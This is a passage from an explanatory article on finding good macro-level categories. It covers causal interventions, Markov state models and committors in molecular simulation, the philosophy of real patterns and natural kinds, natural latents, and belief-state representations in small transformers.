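The estimate is right for every policy only if βⱼ/αⱼ is the same for all components. For education, extra time in kindergarten would have to raise wages as much as extra time in high school. Otherwise the estimate is right only for particular policies, such as one that changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument does.

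In one simulation, the two components have effects of 1 and 2 per unit, and the instrument moves both equally, so the estimate approaches 1.5 as the sample grows. A policy that raises only the first component by one unit has an effect of 1. A policy that raises the second by 3 and lowers the first by 2 also raises the total by one unit, but its effect is 4. The gap between the estimate and a policy's actual effect can be arbitrarily large. Researchers usually can't detect the problem, because data on the aggregate alone can look exactly as if the instrument also affected the outcome directly.

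### Which actions count as interventions?

All these tests assume that people agree on which actions in the world correspond to which interventions in a model. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show why this assumption matters, using a version of the cholesterol case in which LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, and a heart-disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. A model that fits the observational data but contains only total cholesterol predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. But raising LDL alone by 1, which also raises the total by 1, raises the score by 2.

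A defender of the model could answer this apparent refutation by saying that the experimenter must have intervened on heart disease as well. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four reasonable requirements for deciding which actions count as interventions. An action that has the effect predicted for an intervention should count as that intervention. No action should count as two interventions with different predicted effects. Whether an action counts should not depend on which other interventions the model includes. And an action that creates new dependencies between the variables should not count. They prove that anyone who accepts all four must count an action as an intervention exactly when it has the predicted effect. No experiment could then refute a model that fits the observational data.

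One solution is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, but people can disagree about which way is simplest. Suppose there are six positions in a row, with a reward at 1, 3 and 5 and a penalty at 2, 4 and 6. A model that distinguishes only left from right predicts a reward two thirds of the time on the left. This is correct if the simplest way to "go left" is to pick one of the three left-hand positions at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, and position 2 is the closest, going left always brings a penalty.

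Causal abstraction defines macro-level interventions through micro-level ones, which need a definition of their own. Jørgensen and colleagues see artificial neural networks as an exception, since it's clear what setting a neuron's activation means. It is much less clear what counts as making a language model more honest. Developers could use several training methods, and there is no shared convention for deciding whether these are versions of the same intervention.

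## How are better categories found from data?

Most of the tests so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. Researchers usually have only recordings of a system, from which they must estimate both the categories and the probabilities of moving between them. Molecular simulation is a good example because the microstate is fully known. A program calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats this billions of times. The result is a list of *configurations*, or arrangements of the atoms, too long for anyone to read.

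### Markov state models

A *Markov state model* describes a simulation as a Markov chain whose states are groups of configurations. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They describe each configuration by a few features, such as distances between parts of the molecule, and group similar configurations together.
2. They choose a *lag time* τ and count how often the molecule is in group i at one moment and in group j a time τ later. Dividing by the total for group i gives the transition probabilities.
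3. They calculate the eigenvalues λ of the transition matrix and convert each to a relaxation time, t = −τ/ln λ. This is how long the corresponding disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its size.
4. They repeat the calculation with longer lags. If the groups form a Markov chain, the relaxation times stay the same.

Suppose a molecule has four shapes. Shapes 1 and 2 swap freely, and so do 3 and 4, but an energy barrier separates the two pairs. At each step the molecule has a 1% chance of crossing the barrier, and it is equally likely to end up in either shape of whichever pair it is then in. Shapes 2 and 3 look almost the same, so a grouping by looks merges them and keeps 1 and 4 separate. With unlimited data, the slowest relaxation time, in steps, would be:

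| Lag | Grouped by barrier | Grouped by looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.9 |
| 1,000 | 49.5 | 47.9 |

The rising times in the last column are a sign that the groups combine shapes with different futures. A longer lag brings the estimate closer to the truth, but at a lag of 1,000 steps less than a billionth of the original disturbance remains, which is too little to measure with any realistic amount of data.

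The *Chapman-Kolmogorov test* checks the forecasts directly by comparing the transition matrix measured at a long lag with the short-lag matrix multiplied by itself the right number of times. The grouping by looks gives a molecule in shape 1 a 13% chance of being in shape 4 two steps later, but the true chance is 1%. The error arises because the model doesn't track which side of the barrier the molecule was on. *Log-periodic oscillations as real-time signatures of hierarchical dynamics in proteins* (2023) reports a model that passes both tests. Its relaxation times of 145, 1.3 and 0.7 nanoseconds are almost constant over several orders of magnitude of lag.

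A model can pass both tests and still omit the barrier. If shapes 1 and 4 also looked alike, a record of the two appearances would behave like a series of fair coin tosses. It would be Markov at every lag, and nothing in it would reveal the barrier.

### Shape and motion

Two configurations can look alike but take a long time to change into each other, because the change may require passing through a high-energy arrangement, as when a side chain turns inside a tightly packed protein. Conversely, a small molecule drifting in water near a protein it can bind to moves freely between positions that may be far apart. *Perspective* (2014) notes that geometric clustering typically splits this one unbound condition into many states, each of which needs its own data.

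Krivov and Karplus (2004), in *Hidden complexity of free energy surfaces for peptide (protein) folding*, studied a 16-residue protein fragment that folds into a hairpin. Its free energy, which is low for common configurations, formed a simple surface when plotted against one or two measures of folding progress. A map built from a long simulation without projecting onto those measures showed several separate basins in the unfolded state. Folding still followed a single exponential curve, so its overall timing did not reveal these basins.

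*Protein dynamics investigated by inherent structure analysis* found barriers of up to 3 kcal/mol within the folded state of a ten-residue peptide in a 30-nanosecond simulation. At room temperature, a configuration at the top of a 3 kcal/mol barrier is about 160 times rarer than one at the bottom. Clustering the snapshots directly by the average distance between matching atoms hid this structure. *Comparing geometric and kinetic cluster algorithms for molecular simulation data* (Keller, Daura and van Gunsteren, 2010) compared three geometric methods with a kinetic one on a seven-residue peptide. The geometric methods usually found the folded state, but matched the other long-lived states roughly at best.

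A common compromise is to start with very small geometric groups and then merge those that exchange molecules quickly. For a protein made of three strands, *Probing the Nanosecond Dynamics of a Designed Three-Stranded Beta-Sheet* began with 4,000 groups. The approach assumes that nearly identical shapes interconvert quickly, which is a safer assumption for smaller groups. But smaller groups contain less data, and *Hierarchical Nystrom Methods for Constructing Markov State Models for Conformational Dynamics* (2013) warns that many will look almost disconnected from the rest because the simulation rarely visited them.

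### Looking for the slowest changes

Real data rarely pass the eigenvector test for strong lumpability, so researchers look for groups on which the slowest eigenvectors are *nearly* constant. *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction* (2013) explains that a Markov state model approximates each slow eigenvector by a step function, which, apart from sampling error, can only shorten the estimated relaxation times. Of two groupings with the same lag, the one with longer relaxation times therefore describes the slow changes better.

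This gives a score that a computer can maximise, which for reversible systems is the sum of the largest eigenvalues. If we sum the two largest at a lag of one step, the four-shape molecule scores 1.98 when grouped by the barrier and 1.49 when grouped by looks. The *variational approach to Markov processes*, or VAMP, extends the idea to irreversible systems by using singular values instead of eigenvalues. Neural networks can learn the features as well as the groups. *Hierarchical geometric deep learning enables scalable analysis of molecular dynamics* (2025) trains one to maximise the VAMP-2 score, which is the sum of the squared singular values.

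A flexible method can raise its score by fitting noise, so researchers calculate the score on data they kept out of training. *Variational cross-validation of slow dynamical modes in molecular kinetics* (2014) compared eight clustering methods this way on a chain of eight alanine residues. The best sorted configurations into 50 to 200 groups by the angles of the chain's backbone. Methods that chose outlying configurations as group centres did badly.

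More recent comparisons also show that the choice of features matters. *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) collects contributions from specialists who disagree about how best to build these models. One of them, Gerhard Stock, reports that for a small protein called HP35, distances between parts that touch in the folded protein worked better than every alternative his group tried. Other features gave a similar overall picture but often failed to separate forms of the folded state that experiments had found.

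These scores favour slow changes, so they miss differences that fade quickly, even if those differences matter to someone. They can also pick out slow changes that nobody cares about. Vincent Voelz describes this second problem in data from Folding@home, a project that runs very many short simulations on volunteers' computers. If a protein unfolds in just one of them, VAMP treats that outlier as an important slow motion, and researchers have to remove it by hand.

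Edina Rosta and Ahmed Fadhluddin give a numerical example in the same roundtable. They looked for the best way to speed up a model with nine energy wells by adding a limited amount of energy to each state. Optimising for the slowest relaxation made that relaxation 1,308 times faster but slowed their target transition to 0.76 times its original speed. Optimising for the target transition made it 947 times faster.

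### The committor

If the question is about one particular change, the *committor* is a more direct guide. For two end states A and B, it is the probability q that the system, starting from its present configuration, will reach B before A. It is 0 in A and 1 in B, and for every other state i,

q(i) = Σ P(i,j) q(j), with the sum over all states j.

If A is shape 1 and B is shape 4, the committor is 2% for shape 2 and 98% for shape 3. Shapes 2 and 3 look alike, but they are almost at opposite ends of the process. A model that merges them gives the group a committor of 50%, which makes it look like a halfway point even though neither shape is one. Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang check for this error by starting short simulations from candidate halfway configurations and recording where they end up.

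*Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) says that many researchers consider the committor an ideal coordinate for rare events. A coordinate that instead measures progress along a path drawn from the starting structure to the final one captures the mechanism poorly and often gives very inaccurate rates, according to *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026).

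The committor is hard to learn because it depends on very many variables and is almost flat near both end states, A and B. The most informative configurations for training a network are also rare. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, use each estimate of the committor to find more of the rare paths from A to B, then use those paths to improve the estimate. They need to know only the two end states to start.

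Markov state models have often given poor estimates of committors, the probabilities that a system will reach state B before state A. Aaron Dinner and Jonathan Weare trace much of the error to paths that reach A and then B within one lag time, which the model counts as going straight to B. Their method stops each path as soon as it enters either state, and can bring committor estimates within 10% of reference values.

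Two configurations with the same committor can take different routes or very different times to reach B. The committor also depends on the choice of end states. It is therefore a good coordinate for predicting which end state the system reaches first, but not necessarily for anything else.

Some quantities can be calculated without good categories. To find the average time from A to B, researchers can restart each simulation in A whenever it reaches B. Once the process reaches a steady state, the average time is 1 divided by the rate of arrivals in B, no matter how researchers group the configurations in between. Zuckerman uses this to argue that researchers should give up the Markov assumption where they don't need it.

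### Other goals for learning

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) treats the choice of macrostates as a trade-off between predicting chosen quantities accurately and limiting the measurement and computation required. For example, someone who wants to predict only the centre of a flock of birds may be able to leave out most facts about individual birds.

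Causal-state reconstruction aims to predict the record's future. A typical algorithm starts by treating all pasts as one state. It then examines longer and longer pasts and splits a state when the forecasts from the pasts in it differ by more than chance would explain. It misses differences that appear only in pasts longer than the maximum length it examines, and those too small for the data to show.

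For the wet-or-dry record of Oz, separating the first dry day from later ones at two standard errors would take about five years of daily data. Separating the second dry day from those after it would take about 80 years. With ten years of data, the algorithm would probably find only three causal states, but forecasts from those three are almost as good as forecasts from the full set.

In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues train neural networks to maximise effective information (EI). One network compresses the microstate to a few numbers, and another predicts their next values. Running the first network in reverse turns those predicted values into a prediction of the microstate. The prediction error must stay below a limit, because maximising EI alone can produce trivial categories.

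One test of the program NIS+ used an epidemic model with two variables, the shares of healthy and infected people. Given four noisy measurements of these variables, NIS+ predicted ten steps ahead better than the alternatives, even when its training data left out part of the range. However, the user has to choose the number of macro-level variables, and the method assumes that nothing relevant is unobserved. It can also miss a difference if ignoring it keeps the average error within the allowed limit. A leak from one rarely visited state, for example, might hardly change that average.

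### What a summed signal can show

Sometimes the instrument records only grouped data. Ion channels are protein pores in a cell's membrane that open and close. An electrode often records the total current through several channels, which shows how many are open but not which ones. In *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements*, Requadt and Li (2026) ask whether such a record can show that the channels influence one another.

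Suppose s of L channels are open. Each closed channel opens at rate λₛ, and each open one closes at rate μₛ. If the channels are interchangeable and no two switch at exactly the same moment, the number of open channels is itself a Markov chain. It rises at rate (L − s)λₛ and falls at rate sμₛ. Dividing the first rate by L − s and the second by s gives the rates for a single channel. If these single-channel rates change with s, the channels affect one another.

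This works because the method uses the order and timing of the changes. Simpler summaries can miss the interaction, as these examples with two channels show:

| Channels | λ₀, λ₁ | μ₁, μ₂ | Share of time with 0, 1, 2 open | Average stay at 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Interacting | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.5, 0.25, 0.17 |
| Interacting | 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 12.5%, 50%, 37.5% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

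Shares of time alone don't distinguish the first two rows, and lengths of stay alone don't distinguish the first from the third.

Requadt and Li apply the method to two recordings of ryanodine receptors, each with 600,000 measurements over 150 seconds. The best-fitting model had three channels. In the first recording, a closed channel opened about 33 times a second when the others were closed, but only 4.5 times a second when one was open. An open channel closed at a rate of 32 per second when it was the only one open and 272 per second when another was open. The channels therefore seem to inhibit one another.

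The test found no significant interaction for another channel, gramicidin D. This is weak evidence of independence, because the data were so noisy that the estimated opening rate could range from 0.63 to 19, depending on how many channels were open, without the difference being significant.

The conclusion about ryanodine receptors depends on the channels being interchangeable. Two independent channels could appear to inhibit each other strongly if one opens at rate 9 and closes at rate 1, and the other does the reverse. Fitting the model to the number of open channels would give a per-channel opening rate of 5 when both are closed and 1.1 when one is open, and a per-channel closing rate of 1.1 when one is open and 5 when both are. The mistake can't be detected from these averages, but it could be detected from the spread of waiting times, because periods with one channel open would be a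 mixture of long and short ones. The ryanodine receptors were all of the same natural type, which makes such large differences less likely but doesn't exclude them.

### Transitions that nobody has seen

The choice of lag remains a matter of judgement. A longer lag gives hidden differences more time to fade, but the model then can't show anything that happens faster than the lag. Some researchers instead keep a short lag and add a memory kernel. Statistical error bars don't include the error from a badly chosen lag. In *Efficient maximum likelihood parameterization of continuous-time Markov processes* (2015), changing the lag shifted a protein's relaxation times by much more than their error bars, which were calculated assuming that the groups were valid and the Markov property held.

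Rare events are a harder problem. Voelz considers a protein that takes a microsecond to fold and is about 5,000 times more likely to be folded than unfolded, so it unfolds on average once every 5 milliseconds. A 300-microsecond simulation, the length Stock used for HP35, would contain no unfolding event about 94% of the time if it started from the folded state. The resulting model could still have constant relaxation times, pass the Chapman-Kolmogorov test and score well on held-out data, because the held-out data would lack the same transition.

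If a transition doesn't occur in N independent chances, its probability per chance is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A thousand steps in shapes 1 and 2 without a crossing would therefore put the chance of crossing below about 0.3% per step. This limit applies only to departures from configurations that the simulation visited, and gives no information about what lies beyond the barrier.

Starting many simulations from different places makes it easier to find new states, but how often each state appears then depends on where the simulations started. Researchers often correct the counts by forcing them to satisfy *detailed balance*, which means that each transition and its reverse are equally common. Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch warn that this can create false shortcuts between states and usually makes the molecule seem to change too quickly. In a test on a variant of protein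 G, the results were much closer to those of a very long simulation when the analysis used only the largest set of states that the data connected in both directions.

*Detecting Metastable Basins in High Dimensions via Marginal Trajectory Distribution Discrimination* (Jones-McCormick, 2026) proposes a method that works even if no simulation crosses a barrier. The method runs many short simulations from each of two starting points and trains a neural network to tell which starting point a later configuration came from. If the network can do no better than chance, the method puts the two points in the same basin. For the four-shape molecule, starts from shapes 1 and 2 would be impossible to tell apart after one step, but the best possible guess between starts from shapes 2 and 3 would be wrong only 1% of the time.

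The method separates basins but doesn't show how often the molecule crosses between them. It can merge two basins if the network fails to learn the difference between them, and it can't find a basin that no simulation has entered. Evidence from outside the simulation can help with this last problem. Gregory Bowman uses the relaxation-time test mainly to discard very bad models and considers quantitative comparison with experiments the real test.

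## Will observers with different categories come to agree?

Researchers who choose different features, lags or scores can reach different categories for the same system. In Shalizi and Moore's view, observers choose what to measure and predict, and the system's dynamics then determine the categories. Some philosophers think more than one set of categories can be correct, even for the same data. A recent theorem gives conditions under which two observers who make the same predictions must share a concept.

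### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks in what sense beliefs are real, and begins with a simpler case. A picture made of 900 dots shows five black bars, but some of the dots have the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message might describe the bars and list the wrong dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of the errors takes about 730 bits, so the bars are real. If half are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits and no pattern remains.

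Two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, which uses a series of dots, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both can get rich by betting on the next dot, and Jones may earn as much as Brown by placing more bets with less work. Dennett sees no reason to call only one of the patterns real. His test, whether someone can profit by betting on a pattern, still excludes a great deal. For example, he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

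He then applies this to people. Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree about what she will do, and neither is right more often. Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found Ella's real beliefs: "The choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer."

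Brown and Jones have a reason to combine their forecasts. If two different sets of probabilities do equally well on the usual logarithmic score, their average does better than either. But the average takes more work to compute, and it doesn't describe what Ella believes.

Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's idea of real patterns to physics, where one theory may describe particles and another a continuous fluid. He thinks the idea explains only part of how such theories fit together, and that explaining the rest requires treating mathematical structure as more basic than objects.

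### The case for many classifications

The philosopher of biology John Dupré defends a broader pluralism, which he calls promiscuous realism. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, quotes Dupré's thesis that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world", which may cut across one another. The view is realist because the classifications reflect real differences, and promiscuous because none has priority. In his reply to Wilson (1996), Dupré accepts that biologists might yet converge on one conception of species, but argues that the evidence against this is stronger than Wilson allows.

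In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) describes a material that matters to police officers because it stops bullets, to canoeists because it survives jagged rocks, and to materials scientists because of its unusual surface. He concludes that there is no such thing as the class of natural kinds.

In *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, Danks (2015) argues that which scientific theory is best depends partly on what people want to do with it. Two theories of the same subject can therefore each be best for some goal and yet divide the world in incompatible ways. Danks supports this with artificial causal systems and research on how to divide the ocean into regions. He attributes the pluralism to our inability to know the world's objects directly, not to the limits of our minds or to our values.

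Whether a category can be real if it is right only for a purpose depends partly on what realism requires. In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) thinks it reasonable to make human interests central to an account of kinds, but argues that anyone who does so has given up traditional realism about them. An easier question to answer is whether observers who make exactly the same predictions can still end up with different categories.

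### Natural latents

Two observers, Alice and Bob, may agree on every prediction but explain what they see with different hidden, or *latent*, variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. They want to know, for example, when an AI's concepts will translate into human ones.

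They assume that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They also assume *mediation*, which means that each observer's variable Λ explains all the dependence between the parts:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

A variable satisfies *redundancy* if either part alone is enough to determine it:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes two pictures that share green lines, while each has its own random purple ones. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture. Someone who already knows the green lines learns nothing about one picture's purple lines from the other's.

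The theorem is that Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob could use if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent is enough because its value can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. When the value of Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's.

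The converse holds because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. X₁ satisfies mediation because once Bob knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it, and the same argument works for X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of every hidden variable Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If both observers use natural latents, each observer's variable is a function of the other's, and the two variables differ only in their labels, as Davidson's temperature scales do. The theorem also allows for small errors. If Bob's variable leaves ε bits of mutual information between the parts unexplained, and each part leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

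### A coin and a molecule

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The first batch determines its own majority side, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about it. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, nearly all of it from coins close to fair.

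The majority side explains too little to be a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority side accounts for only 0.9 of them. Even if we know that both batches are mostly heads, for example, the exact share of heads in one still helps to predict the share in the other. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, because it explains all 3.9 bits and each batch gives a good estimate of it.

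Another of their examples is a Markov chain in which one feature of the state hardly ever changes while everything else quickly mixes. The lasting feature is then nearly a natural latent between an earlier state and a later one. The molecule with four shapes, which has a 1% chance per step of crossing its energy barrier, is a chain of this kind. Let X₁ be its shape now and X₂ its shape some steps later. The side of the barrier it is on now mediates exactly, and its present shape reveals that side, but its later shape may not:

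| Steps between X₁ and X₂ | Uncertainty X₂ leaves about the original side (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

When the two shapes are separated by one step, anyone whose variable fully explains the link between them can tell which side the molecule started on, to within 0.16 bits. Grouping shapes by looks doesn't fully explain the link, because it merges shapes 2 and 3, which lie on opposite sides. After 100 steps, the molecule has had so many chances to cross that its original side is no longer a natural latent.

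### Noise and the last half bit

Natural latents often don't exist. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces the copy. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses this case to show how fragile the exact conditions for a natural latent are. The two tosses still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of heads and tails is possible, so any quantity that each toss alone determines with certainty must be constant, and a constant explains none of the dependence between the tosses.

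Here X₁ is still a good approximation, since X₂ leaves only 0.05 bits of uncertainty about it. With more noise, X₁ is no longer a good approximation. If X₂ differs from X₁ 10% of the time, the tosses share 0.53 bits of information, but the simplest variable that explains their dependence carries 0.87 bits.

The weather in Oz has no exact natural latent between one day and the next either. Any weather can follow rain, so a quantity that can be determined from either day's weather alone must be constant. Grouping the weather into "bad" and "nice" still preserves the dynamics. Lumpability requires today's category to predict tomorrow's, but it doesn't require tomorrow's weather to reveal today's category.

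*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how close to natural a variable can be. It measures the redundancy error by the *remainder*, the information about Λ that one part would add for someone who already knows the other. For any variable and any two parts,

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two remainders. The right side is the information Λ carries beyond what the parts share, plus whatever dependence it leaves unexplained. For two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ, a variable that explains everything must have a remainder of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits on one side or the other:

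| Correlation | Information shared (bits) | Smallest possible remainder (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 |

The remainder grows as the measurements become more alike, but it is zero when they are identical. Similarly, a second batch of coin flips doubles the data about the bias, which adds about half a bit however long the batches are.

A remainder of half a bit matters less when the parts share a lot of information. Two batches of a million flips, for example, share about 8.9 bits. Leaving a little of the shared information unexplained also reduces the remainder. At a correlation of 0.8, ignoring 0.05 of the 0.74 shared bits lowers the smallest possible remainder from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. But for nearly identical measurements, no variable can bring both the remainder and the unexplained information below about 0.2 bits.

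### Almost the same predictions

Dennett's interpreters disagree about what Ella will do, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which observers nearly agree but their natural latents differ substantially.

A channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but allows a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, that it is unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that it is noise, and gives the same tiny chance to its being a copy. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty, though each is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. The gap between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is as much evidence as 50 heads in a row would give that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.

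A different construction, which redraws each part given the others, partly fixes this. Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the variable implies about the message, but they still disagree about how likely each value is. The general bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. One reader objected that nothing needs fixing, because a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. In the example, if the channel always works the same way, one message would give far more than 50 bits of evidence and end the disagreement. The counterexample is a more serious problem when such evidence is unavailable.

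### Who chooses the parts?

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so the bias is far from natural when each roll is treated as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell get much better bounds by treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) notes that the approach derives shared abstract concepts from agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Dupré's and Danks's pluralism therefore largely survives, since people with different purposes may care about different observables.

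*Condensation*, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, allows many hidden variables, each relevant to some of the observations. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he considers a random walk. One can describe the walk by its position at a chosen cut point, then at further cut points on either side, and so on. Given the position at any cut, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it, so every choice of cuts gives a sound description.

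Two such descriptions may have no variable in common. Suppose one includes the position at step 500 and the other includes the positions at steps 490 and 510. If each step is one unit left or right, the position at step 500 typically varies by about 22 units, but those two positions determine it to within about two. Each variable in one description therefore corresponds roughly to a few in the other. Eisenstat wants to know whether something similar holds for different renormalisation schemes applied to a magnet near its critical temperature.

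### From existence to translation

Even when the theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, that function may be hard to find or compute. Suppose Bob's variable is an encrypted copy of X₁. It still mediates, so any natural latent Alice uses is a function of it, but computing that function requires breaking the encryption. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

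They also give reasons to expect observers' categories to converge, though no guarantee that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the parts and the largest that every part reveals. Systems that have little capacity, or that can't rely on any single input, should therefore tend to use it. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies already have suitable candidates for the meanings. But people share their senses and needs as well as their environment, so agreement among people is weak evidence that the environment alone would lead every observer to these concepts.

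### How this differs from causal states

Causal states are unique only among groupings of pasts, which leaves out variables such as the hidden state of the two-state machine that displays 0s and 1s. Someone who knows the machine's design can explain the display by this hidden state, A or B, which carries 1 bit. Someone who knows only the display uses its causal states, which carry about 2.71 bits. Both observers give every sequence the same probability, and the display's past and future are independent given either variable. But neither variable determines the other, because the hidden state carries too little information to determine the causal state, and after any 0 the causal state leaves the hidden state uncertain.

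If the causal state were a natural latent between past and future, this couldn't happen. A causal state always mediates between the two, and the past always determines it, so it is natural exactly when the future alone would reveal it too. The uncertainty that the future leaves about it is C − E, the statistical complexity minus the predictive information:

| Record | C (bits) | C − E (bits) |
|---|---|---|
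| Lamp that repeats red, red, green | 1.58 | 0 |
| Energy of the argon, every millisecond | 33.3 | 4.4 |
| Wet or dry in Oz | 2.66 | 2.64 |

Anyone who fully explains the lamp's record must therefore track its place in the cycle, whatever hidden variables they use. But someone who sees the full weather in Oz has no need to count dry spells.

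## Do AI models represent the states that drive what they predict?

Someone who records only whether each day in Oz is wet or dry has to work out the chance that a dry day is nice rather than snowy. That chance is a *belief state*, a probability distribution over hidden states given the observations so far. A language model is in a similar position because it assigns probabilities to the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) using text that is only indirect evidence of what produced it. Researchers have therefore looked for belief states inside trained networks.

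### Why prediction calls for beliefs

Suppose a machine outputs a 0, then a 1, then a fresh random bit, and keeps repeating this cycle. Someone who starts watching at a random moment and sees 0 then 1 knows the random bit comes next. Someone who sees 1 then 0 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second.

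A network that merged these two histories would predict the next symbol just as well, but it would predict the following one less well. So even training a network only to predict the next token favors separating histories whenever any part of their futures differs, which is the rule that defines causal states. The argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward and has no further access to earlier tokens. It is weaker for a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most current language models, because a transformer can access the earlier tokens at every step.

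If the source is a hidden Markov model, an ideal observer updates the belief after each token x by

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance that each state produces x and moves to each possible next state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

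### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this idea on a source called Mess3. It has three hidden states. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then displays the letter that matches its new state (A, B or C) 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. These are the ideal observer's beliefs after a few short histories:

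| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities sum to one, each belief is a point in a triangle. Every new letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next letter shrinks that copy again. The points for all possible histories form a fractal.

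Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. At each position in the text, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. In this network the list had 64 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear formula that turned the 64 numbers into three probabilities. When they plotted those probabilities, the fractal appeared.

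Fitting such a formula might produce a spurious pattern, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

However, Mess3 can't show whether the network represents more than the odds for the next letter. The chance that the next letter is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the chance of state 1, so anyone who knows the correct odds for the next letter can calculate the beliefs. The researchers therefore used a second source that produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit.

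All the network's layers together contained a good linear representation of these 36 states, but no single layer did. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-bit odds accounted for only 31%. The network therefore represented distinctions that made no difference to the next bit.

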